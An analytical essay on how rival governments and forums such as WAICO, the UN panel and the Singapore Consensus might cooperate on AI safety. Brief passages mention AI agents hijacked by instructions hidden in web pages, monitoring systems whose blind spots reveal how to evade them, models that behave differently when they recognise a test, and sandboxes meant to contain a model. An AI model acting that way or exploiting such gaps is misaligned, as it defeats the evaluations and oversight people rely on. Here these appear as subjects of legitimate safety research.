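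McGuire's answer is for Washington to prohibit anyone, anywhere, from running Chinese models on American chips, and to stop American cloud companies from offering those models. Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, and almost all the specialised chips that can run it come from American companies, so a ban could affect even a developer that had agreed to nothing. But it would be difficult to enforce. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, so the controls had already failed once in a third country.

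Allies also have reason to doubt that trust will get them access to American models. The order in June applied to them as well as to China, and the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset", Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026). The European Union responded by stressing digital sovereignty. *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (Axios, 2026) reports that an Emirati minister said his country wanted "strategic autonomy" through work with trusted partners. A government that fears losing American models at a few days' notice has good reason to keep a Chinese one in reserve.

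China took advantage of this on the last day of the G7 summit, when its foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join what became WAICO. The State Department replies that Chinese offers of partnership lead to dependence on Chinese infrastructure and poor technical standards. Governments outside the two camps seem to be considering technology from both. Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network, yet the head of its ICT commission told Capelouto that "America leads the pack", and he is developing a system on which local start-ups can use models from either country. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. These are only two cases, but they suggest that countries outside an American coalition will not automatically become Chinese customers.

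American pressure could change that. In its August draft of the letter telling countries to choose a camp, the State Department wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to The Jerusalem Post. Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), political scientist Ian Bremmer welcomed Pax Silica as overdue but doubted that making countries choose was wise, partly because President Trump's policies may not last. Membership can also be unpopular at home. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026).

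### Agreeing first and widening later

Supporters can reply that a small group only has to start the work. Amodei's coalition was meant to grow, and some international rules have spread this way. In 1989 the G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and China joined in 2007. Banks elsewhere had a strong reason to follow its standards because they needed to do business with banks in the founding countries. China could also adopt the standards without giving up its own banking industry.

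For AI, the allies would first have to write an agreement worth joining. It might include a test of whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided and specify what the developer must do if it can. Neither the Pax Silica Declaration nor the June statement contains anything like this.

The terms would also have to be ones China could accept while remaining a competitor. Under Amodei's bargain, adversaries would get the benefits of AI if they stopped competing with democracies, and a country whose developers are less than a year behind has little reason to agree. McGuire's controls would make refusal more damaging to China, but they might also convince Beijing that any safety standard from the same coalition was another way to hold China back. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state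 newspaper, already describes the November signatories as an "exclusive small circle" acting in the name of security.

The coalition would have to admit outsiders while they still needed what it controls. McGuire believes Chinese companies remain heavily reliant on American computing power, but DeepSeek's reported work with Huawei's chips suggests this may not last. The rule in the draft letter would also be an obstacle. If Washington applied it to a safety agreement, members of WAICO would have to leave that organisation before they could join, and China is unlikely to leave an organisation it has just founded.

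Allies could also widen an agreement without admitting new members. They could design a test together, publish the parts that would not help an attacker, and let Chinese laboratories run it on their own models. American and British evaluators could begin with Kimi K3 by telling its developer, Moonshot, about any safeguards that failed.

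## The view that all states should sit at one table

Even if a coalition later admitted outsiders, most of the world would have had no part in writing its first rules. Supporters of universal forums want every state present from the start, partly because harm from AI crosses borders. Someone in Brazil can download a Chinese model, run it on rented machines in Malaysia and attack a hospital in Ireland. An agreement among the countries that build the best models would not cover many of the places where people misuse them. This is a good argument for global arrangements to report accidents, share warnings and investigate attacks. It is a weaker argument for a global approach to testing models before release, because that testing depends on perhaps a dozen companies in a few countries.

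Most states have no company near the frontier of AI and little influence over the states that do. In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General examined seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 belonged to none.

Supporters add that rules written by a few governments lack legitimacy, which matters in practice because a government is more likely to enforce rules it helped to write. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand, as the White House says, enforcement can depend on a country with no leading AI developer. But legitimacy isn't the only way to get rules adopted, as the spread of the G7's money-laundering standards shows. And a text that 193 governments can all accept may commit them to very little.

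### Three supporters with different aims

The UN secretariat, the Chinese government and many developing countries all call for inclusive governance of AI, but they want different things from it.

The secretariat wants common evidence and compatible rules, with the UN at the centre. In Shanghai in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for affordable computing, more training and standards that countries would mutually recognise, according to Caixin Global (2026). Those standards would cover model testing, risk identification and liability, so his version is the closest of the three to a technical safety agenda. He also said the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development.

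Beijing's aims are more political. At the same conference, Xi Jinping urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, as Capelouto reported. A forum that adopted this principle would be condemning American chip controls. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes China's position as giving development as much attention as safety. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), China's strategy is to court developing countries and use their influence to help set international norms.

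Leaders of developing countries brought their own priorities to Shanghai. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, Caixin Global reported. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office of WAICO. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, raised safety, but his concerns were online fraud, scams and human trafficking. Someone who has lost their savings to a voice-cloning scam may reasonably care more about fraud than about whether a frontier model can escape its developer's control.

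These countries can get access without the United States and China at one table, and may do better if the two rivals bid against each other, as long as neither makes them choose. They have more to gain from a shared forum on safety, because few of them can test a frontier model themselves and they would otherwise have to trust its supplier.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

Until recently the United States and China could agree at the UN. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus. Later that year it also adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as connecting AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. Each government supported the other's text. In August 2025, again without a vote, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up the Independent International Scientific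 Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. More than 2,600 people applied through an open call. Guterres then proposed members, balanced by region and gender, for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality, and UN employees are ineligible. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and each year it writes a summary that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It has no mandate to cover military uses, inspect laboratories or test models. It can give governments a common account of the evidence, but it is poorly suited to helping engineers compare their methods.

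Consensus broke down over the appointments to the panel. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 nominees by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. The American delegate said the panel went well beyond the UN's mandate.

The timing of American decisions weakens the argument that separate technology leads to separate forums. The United States had issued two rounds of chip controls before it backed the Chinese resolution in 2024, and it opposed the panel only after a change of president. Domestic politics therefore explains the American vote better than the split in technology does, although the rise of DeepSeek in early 2025 may also have hardened attitudes.

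The panel is still shared, with two American and two Chinese members. One of the Chinese members is Wang Jian, who designed Alibaba's cloud system and now runs a government-backed research institute. At the UN meetings in Geneva in July, Capelouto found him among the Chinese officials and executives pitching open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere. Wang's double role shows how hard it is to keep a scientific panel separate from the contest over whose models the world will use, although Western members have employers and opinions too.

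The panel presented its first report at the Global Dialogue, held in Geneva alongside AI for Good, a large technology fair run by the UN's telecommunications agency. The Dialogue was open to all member states. The United States sent working-level officials, who argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The heads of the frontier laboratories stayed away, as did the Trump administration officials who have pressed hardest for tighter control of American AI. Microsoft, Google and Meta were well represented, so some American expertise was present.

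The Assembly did not ask the Dialogue to negotiate anything. Its main product is a nonbinding summary by its two co-chairs. The meeting gave governments the panel's findings and a chance to respond to them, which has some value for a country that belongs to no other AI forum but offers little to a specialist who wants to discuss how to monitor an AI agent. The next session is due in New York in 2027.

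### How WAICO is meant to work

A week later China launched its own organisation, WAICO, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) calls it an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is not part of the UN system, and the General Assembly does not control its budget or decisions.

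Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November, China counted 38 founding members, Cao and Sun (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *Foreign Ministry Welcomes More Countries Joining WAICO*.

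Governments that signed the agreement still have to ratify it before the organisation can begin operating. China became the first to do so when the National People's Congress Standing Committee (2026) approved it on 6 November. Kazakov (2026) reported in *Agreement on Creating the World AI Cooperation Organization Accepted* that Russia's government accepted it on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing. The Chinese foreign ministry was still describing WAICO that month as an organisation in preparation.

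WAICO will have only two organs, a Council of all members that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, analysed the voting rules. Two-thirds of the members must attend for the Council to decide anything. They must first try to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. China has no veto under these rules. If all 38 signatories ratify and only the required 26 attend a meeting, 18 votes could carry a decision that China opposed. At a full meeting, China would need 12 allies to block a decision.

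Formal votes may matter less than money and staff. The Council will consider fair geographical distribution when it elects its chair, but Magliveras notes that the agreement gives no details of the chair's powers. According to CEIAS, little is known about how WAICO will fund its work. If China provides most of the budget, the building and the officials, other members may rarely want to outvote it.

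Safety appears among WAICO's aims but has no programme of its own. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, finds a commitment to reduce risks and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". It then lists three priorities for the organisation's work:

- building AI skills and capacity in developing countries
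- matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it
- supporting the UN's role and its development goals

None of these would require a member to test a model, report an accident or hold back a dangerous capability. Sun and Zhou (2026) reported for Xinhua in *WAICO to Focus on Three Areas of Work* that Chinese officials have also promised that joining will place no unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves some room for safety rules, but the promise is meant to reassure governments that don't want such rules.

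Standards are the most likely route to technical safety work. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards and making systems work together among WAICO's functions. A working group on standards could take up test methods, but it could equally spend its time making other countries' public services compatible with Chinese products.

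### Chinese models and training

China's offer to developing countries is more concrete than WAICO's programme. Caixin Global reported that Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, centres for applying AI in partnership with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, and an AI weather-warning system called Mazu for 30 countries. The training is modest, since 130 developing countries sharing the places equally would each get fewer than eight a year.

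Open-weight models probably matter more, because any country with the necessary computers can run them. Chatham House points out that Kimi K3 is near the top of one performance ranking and much cheaper to run than the leading American models. A ministry that cannot afford a frontier laboratory can adapt such a model to its own language and records. George Chen of the Asia Group, an advisory firm, told KrASIA that China also saw a chance to present itself as a steadier partner after American export controls interrupted access to Anthropic's Claude models.

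Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, calls the offer a potential "tech trap". He argues that China wants to export everything from chips and cloud services to training and governance, and that the more a country adopts, the harder leaving will be. His argument applies better to infrastructure than to models. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it if relations with Beijing worsen and replace it later, but replacing Chinese data centres would be much harder once it has trained its engineers on them and written Chinese specifications into its procurement rules.

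An open model also reflects its developer's choices. Capelouto met officials in Geneva who were wary of Chinese models because the developers had not disclosed their training data and studies had found that the models' answers on sensitive topics leaned towards Beijing's view. For example, an economic agency that asked a DeepSeek-based assistant about semiconductor policy might get advice influenced by China's position on Taiwan. Western models have leanings too, and users can at least modify an open model. Doing that well takes skills that many of these governments lack, which is a reason to want independent testing as well as training in how to use the product.

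Another criticism is that China's AI diplomacy offers little to depend on. Capelouto quotes the technology analyst Kyle Chan, who says it does not "have much substance". CEIAS describes China's bid for leadership as more aspiration than impact so far, but warns Europe not to dismiss it. The criticism is fair for 2026, but WAICO is less than five months old and has barely begun to collect ratifications. A lack of results by the end of 2027 would be much stronger evidence for it.

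### Whether WAICO is a shared forum

WAICO is not currently a shared forum, because the United States does not belong to it. SESEC's list of 37 members also omits the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Israel, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China is the only member with developers close to the frontier, so a safety discussion there would include Chinese engineers but nobody from a rival foreign laboratory to question their methods.

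It does not represent all developing countries either. A Chinese research centre cited by SESEC estimates that the 37 members have nearly half the world's territory and population, but China alone accounts for about two-fifths of those people. Thirteen of Africa's 54 countries are members. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates have not joined, although they belong to BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China. Representatives of about 80 countries and international organisations attended the high-level meeting in Shanghai in July, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many governments were evidently willing to attend without joining.

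WAICO's defenders reply that any state may join. Sun and Zhou reported that members also remain free to work with others, which is more permissive than Washington's draft letter telling countries to choose a camp. *AI Diplomacy Divides the World* (Chen, 2026) treats WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica as rival camps that will probably force countries to take sides. So far, most of that pressure has come from the American side. But open membership is not much use to a government whose main rival designed, hosts and probably finances the organisation. Washington would be unlikely to join even if it were friendlier to international bodies, much as Beijing would be unlikely to join a global AI organisation based in San Francisco.

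Defenders can also point to Guterres, who attended the signing and praised China's open-source models. His presence shows that the secretariat would rather work with WAICO than compete with it. But his presence does not make WAICO a UN body, and his term ends this month, so his successor may take a different view. The Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily (2026) defends WAICO in *Global AI Governance Depends on Action*, arguing that developing countries are badly under-represented and that governance is fragmented. WAICO may help with representation, but it adds to the fragmentation because it is another organisation outside the UN.

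The American retreat from multilateral bodies is a better defence of China. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, about half of them in the UN system, so China cannot reasonably take all the blame for states meeting separately. But the United States did attend the Dialogue in Geneva, and two Americans sit on the scientific panel. The UN's forums therefore remain shared in a way that WAICO is not, though they offer less on technical safety than their membership might suggest.

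WAICO could become more widely shared without American membership. SESEC notes that WAICO's Council may create working groups and admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer. The Council could set up a group on testing open-weight models and invite Britain to observe. The group could perhaps start with Kimi K3, which British officials have already assessed with their American colleagues. Chinese engineers would then hear criticism of a model that both sides can run, and smaller countries considering it could listen.

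## The view that rivals can still discuss a narrow set of safety topics

People who hold the narrowest of the four views want American and Chinese researchers to discuss only subjects on which each side benefits from the other's competence. That is a smaller proposal than a WAICO working group with British observers, which would still need governments to agree on a host and a guest list.

In the early 1960s the United States set a nuclear precedent for such talks by sharing with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from detonating a weapon without authority. Americans would have suffered from an unauthorised Soviet launch, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Supporters of narrow talks on AI are looking for similar subjects, where the danger is shared and explaining the remedy reveals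 little.

Rival governments can fairly easily find a danger they share. In April 2026 scientists from China and the West met in London and signed a statement, which appears in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Widespread Harm to Society* (2026). They expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Such attackers could use a model from either country, so each government has some interest in how well the other's developers detect misuse. But both governments will want to keep the ability to attack each other's networks, and neither will discuss safeguards that would take it away.

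It is much harder to say whether researchers can discuss remedies without handing over capability.

### Four risks and four areas of research

The most systematic attempt at an answer comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They consider four risks to a country that works with a rival:

- The work could make AI systems more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
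- It could help the rival in particular, by giving it knowledge or resources it lacked.
- It could reveal secrets about something other than AI. For example, researchers cannot estimate how much damage an AI-driven attack would do to a power grid without knowing the grid's weak points.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They then assess these risks in four areas of research. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as what a developer should report after an accident. Infrastructure is the shared computers and software that researchers use. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do.

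| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

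Protocols are best suited to cooperation between rivals because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification is nearly as suitable, since confirming a claim about a system seldom improves the system. Infrastructure is the least suitable. A computer cluster that two countries build for safety research could also train a dangerous model, and connecting it to existing national facilities might reveal how those work. The risk of cooperating on evaluations depends largely on their subject. A test for biased answers gives away very little, but a test for skill with biological weapons may contain knowledge that few people have. Bucknall and colleagues consider cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations more challenging, but do not advise against it.

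These ratings are specialists' judgements, and nobody has measured the risks. The paper also leaves the benefits of each area for later research, so a topic could be safe to discuss but not worth holding a meeting about. None of the authors gave an affiliation with a Chinese institution or a company that builds frontier models. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which helped to organise the London meeting and has an interest in such meetings being possible. The "minimal" harm rating for protocols also looks too low, because the paper describes governments and companies using standards bodies to advance their own interests at others' expense.

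A more serious gap is that none of the four areas covers methods of training a model to behave better, which is a large part of what developers mean by safety. The paper's introduction gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of a safety method that also improves performance, but the ratings don't cover it. In this method, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. The choice of areas therefore partly explains why no rating is higher than moderate.

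### Three topics put to the test

Suppose the two governments promised to notify each other before training any model with more than a certain amount of computation. To check the promise, each would need a trustworthy measure of the computation used in the other's training runs. Chips could log their own activity, and inspectors could compare those logs with the machines in a data centre and spot-check chip shipments.

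Work on such a method would do little to advance AI, because counting calculations doesn't teach anyone to build a better model. It also wouldn't help one side much more than the other if both agreed beforehand what a check could reveal. Members of the Open Skies Treaty did this for surveillance flights over one another's territory by agreeing on the resolution of the sensors. The secrets at risk concern hardware, since engineers might need to know how a chip works inside and an inspector might notice how a data centre is protected. A designer could also hide a flaw in the method that lets one country cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the method in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

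So rivals could discuss this method at modest risk, but it doesn't fully exist yet. In 2025 the paper described its development as "nascent". The split in hardware adds to the work, because a method would have to run on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips and each side would have to trust it on the other's. Some promises are also far harder to check than others. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An inspector could confirm that only by looking inside nuclear command systems, which neither country would allow.

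A test set for a dangerous capability does worse. It might contain several hundred questions on altering viruses, with expert answers, to show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Writing the questions doesn't make any model stronger, but a developer who wants that capability can use the score as a target. The techniques evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance can also be valuable in themselves. Telling a language model to "think step by step" once improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some products. The expert answers could be the most sensitive part, since they might help a person as much as a model.

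Sharing the questions would also damage the test, because a developer who has seen them can train a model to answer them wrongly. The model would then look harmless even though it isn't.

Most of these problems come from the test questions and answers, not the method. Two countries could agree on how many attempts a model gets, what tools it may use, how to score it and what result should delay a release, and then each write its own questions. Government evaluators in allied countries already work in a similar way. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argues for openness about methods and "selective disclosure" of chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber test data. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early trials of secure computing environments that keep test data private during an evaluation.

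Evaluators can keep their test questions secret more easily when a model's weights are open. American evaluators can run a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers and tell its developer only the overall result, but Chinese evaluators testing an American model would normally have to send their questions to the American company's servers.

The third topic is a technique that makes models more reliable, such as a way of training AI agents to ignore hostile instructions hidden in a web page. Sharing it reveals no state secrets and gives little opening for sabotage, but it would help a company that is behind build a more capable product. Customers hesitate to give an agent access to their email or bank account if a stranger can hijack it, so preventing hijacking also makes the agent more worth buying. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann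 and colleagues (2026) call unreliability and poor security leading obstacles to the adoption of agents, and progress on them "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard".

That doesn't settle whether to share it. If researchers have already published a technique, discussing it gives little away. If they haven't, a government might still accept some loss of advantage in order to have fewer hijacked agents worldwide, as the United States did with nuclear locks. But techniques that help sell products will probably spread anyway, because every developer has a reason to look for them. A joint meeting is more useful for precautions that cost money and attract no customers, such as holding back a finished model for a month of tests. A developer that fears taking such a precaution alone benefits from learning that its rivals take it too.

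The premise that safety can be separated from capability is therefore partly true. Researchers can separate the two fairly well in verification and testing methods, but poorly in training methods. Even within one subject, a discussion can become unsafe if someone shows the test questions themselves.

### Weaknesses, spying and delay

Sceptics also worry that a frank conversation would reveal weaknesses. An engineer who explains that a monitoring system misses a certain kind of attack has told the other side how to get past it. Software companies handle a similar problem by fixing a flaw before they describe it publicly. AI developers could do the same with many safeguards, but not with copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Waiting for fixes also slows the exchange, which matters if the London group was right to expect serious attacks within a year.

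Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes starting with "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two sides would begin by sharing limited information about incidents, including some that are already public, and share more over time. This lowers the risk, though they may learn little from each other at first if they discuss only public incidents.

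Talks can also serve as cover for gathering intelligence, and some people see that as a reason to hold them. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' view that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that too, which gives them a reason to send people who know less or say less. Talks can still be worth holding if each side learns something about the other, as with the Open Skies flights. But the gains might be uneven, because American developers keep more of their work secret and an American engineer who talks too freely has more to give away.

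Meeting organizers usually protect companies' secrets by inviting academics, who don't know the secrets and so cannot reveal them. This works, but these academics have often never seen how a frontier model behaves before release.

The last worry is that a government could cite talks as a reason to postpone its own regulation, or demand looser chip controls in return for attending. At the Brookings event in October, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for such negotiations, and he preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines.

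Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment in effect answered the same worry when he argued for exchanges that don't require either side to restrain itself. His examples were how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model, how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build a sandbox, or closed environment, that contains a model. This seems the better answer, because if neither government has to wait for an agreement before acting, the other gains very little by dragging out the talks. The participants could still waste several years on polite meetings, so they should be able to name something that changed after each one.

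### Who meets where

Several forums already bring together researchers on these subjects, and they differ mainly in whether Chinese participants, the US government and the companies' own engineers attend.

| Forum | Americans and Chinese | Staff of frontier developers | Output | Latest meeting or edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior scientists from both | Academics founded it and are its best-known members | Joint statements | London, April 2026 |
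| Singapore Consensus and its conference | Researchers from both, but no US government body | Yes, from both countries | Research priorities and a guide to managing AI agents | Singapore, May 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report | Scientists from both | Independent experts control the content | A review of the evidence | February 2026 |
| Network of government AI institutes | United States but not China | Industry representatives attend some meetings | Joint tests and advice for evaluators | Seoul, July 2026 |
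| China AI Safety and Development Association | Chinese members, with American and other guests | Chinese laboratories belong, and companies attend | Closed meetings, and work on tests and standards | Shanghai, July 2026 |

The London meeting in April was the fifth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, launched the series in October 2023. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At each meeting, the scientists try to agree on a short text. This year they asked governments and developers to set thresholds for cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They wanted a "legal compact" for this, not just voluntary promises. For open-weight models, they asked developers to filter dangerous biological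 knowledge out of the training data.

Much of the London statement concerns what each country should do at home. For example, it calls for the leading AI countries to develop "domestic capacity" to test models for cyberattack skills. Bucknall and colleagues classify this kind of cooperation as coordination, because the parties pursue a common goal separately, and reserve "collaboration" for joint work. Coordination avoids most of the risks in their table because neither side needs to see the other's tests, but each country also can't be sure that the other is doing anything.

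Singapore's conference draws a wider range of people. The first, in April 2025, produced a consensus among more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, which Singapore's organisers wrote for the OECD. The second, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries. Its contributors included employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. All contributed in a personal capacity. Huawei employees took part even though the company is on the US Entity List.

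The list of contributors includes nobody from DeepSeek or Moonshot, two of the companies behind the best-known Chinese open-weight models. Officials came from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and from the EU's AI Office, but none came from the US government.

The resulting document sets research priorities for the whole field, and Casper and colleagues mark some of them as "areas of mutual interest", where sharing carries little risk for competitors. These areas include certain verification methods, risk management standards and some evaluations. Casper and colleagues compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on aviation safety. The comparison makes cooperation on AI look easier than it is, because public authorities investigate air crashes whether or not the manufacturer agrees, and neither manufacturer suspects the other of preparing to use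 its aircraft against it.

This year's edition also has a companion report on AI agents, with ten principles such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. Bucknall and colleagues would class these as protocols, the area where rivals have least to fear. That may be why engineers from so many competing companies were willing to contribute.

The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to the report's advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content. The names on the 2026 report include Russell, Yao, Zhang and another Chinese scientist, Yi Zeng, but no nominee of the US government. The American and Chinese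 governments both supported the interim edition of May 2024. The report gives both sides the same account of the evidence, which helps them prepare for a conversation, but it doesn't let readers put questions to foreign engineers.

### The government network and its missing member

The forum with the most practical experience of testing does not include China. Government institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the EU, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Members had already tried a joint test using Britain's Inspect software and Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company). The American and British institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release that December.

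A year later, at a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. The UK government, the new coordinator, announced that it would now be called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The narrower subject could in principle suit a shared forum, because scientists who disagree about what AI should be allowed to do can still agree on how to measure what it does. But the American institute, CAISI, doesn't seem to see the network that way, since its parent agency, NIST (2026), promised that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

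In Seoul in July, the network completed its first best-practice guide, written for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, keep records and bring out a model's full abilities. Bucknall and colleagues thought the last topic could be particularly sensitive, but the network published its advice publicly, so Chinese evaluators can read it. The members presumably judged that general advice would not help a rival much. If so, secrecy cannot justify excluding Chinese evaluators from the discussions that produced the guide, although it could still justify excluding them from joint tests of unreleased models.

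In February 2025, China created a body that could join the network, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes it as China's attempt to join international discussions after being left out of the network at the start. CnAISDA was still not a member when the network met in Seoul. Unlike the British and American institutes, it was founded by universities, laboratories and think tanks, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and CAICT, the government research academy that invited foreign organisations to pool their testing methods this summer.

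Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call the institute's creation a pivotal moment but say it faces substantial challenges at home and growing geopolitical tension. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* likewise finds that leading experts face obstacles in turning ambition into influence. An invitation from the network would therefore bring in good scientists, but perhaps no one who could order a Chinese company to change a release.

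On 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed evening session in Shanghai on testing frontier models and protecting critical infrastructure, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented his team's work on automated evaluation, and a researcher from the Shanghai laboratory described a way of grading how mature a developer's safety practices are. One evening is too short for close technical work with that many people, but it is long enough for foreign evaluators to find out whom to contact in Shanghai.

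### A small circle, and what it has changed

The same few people are involved in many of these efforts. Bengio helped found the Dialogues, chairs the International AI Safety Report, sits on the Singapore steering committee and, as Tanner and colleagues note, co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. Yao helped found the Dialogues, advises on the report, sits on the Singapore committee and opened CnAISDA's session in July. Sören Mindermann was a lead writer of the Singapore document and co-wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, which the document cites in support of its "areas of mutual interest".

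This has advantages, because people who have argued over drafts for three years can speak frankly, and a scientist in Beijing is more likely to answer an email from someone he knows. But it also makes agreement between these documents weaker evidence than it looks. Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw views of risk converging, partly because the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report raise similar issues, but Bengio led the work on both. The group could also shrink quickly if one government discouraged its scientists from attending. Chan told the Brookings audience that official approval from Beijing matters a great deal for such exchanges, which is one reason he welcomed the official dialogue and the channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September.

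There is not much evidence that the shared forums have changed what developers do. Their clearest influence has been on other researchers' documents, and it has not yet reached data centres. *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the IDAIS meeting in Venice, called for independent research on verification. Bucknall and colleagues cited that meeting when they chose verification as one of their four areas, and this year's Singapore document lists hardware that would let companies and governments prove they are keeping their promises.

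The guide to AI agents is closer to practice because it draws on what leading developers already do, so one can't credit it with changing those developers. It might help smaller companies that copy them. The Singapore document acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will achieve little unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

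The United States now has part of the pre-release testing that the London scientists wanted, though probably not because of their statement. In May, CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June, President Trump signed an order under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a new frontier model before its release. The scientists had asked for a legal compact, but the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing and does not directly address testing.

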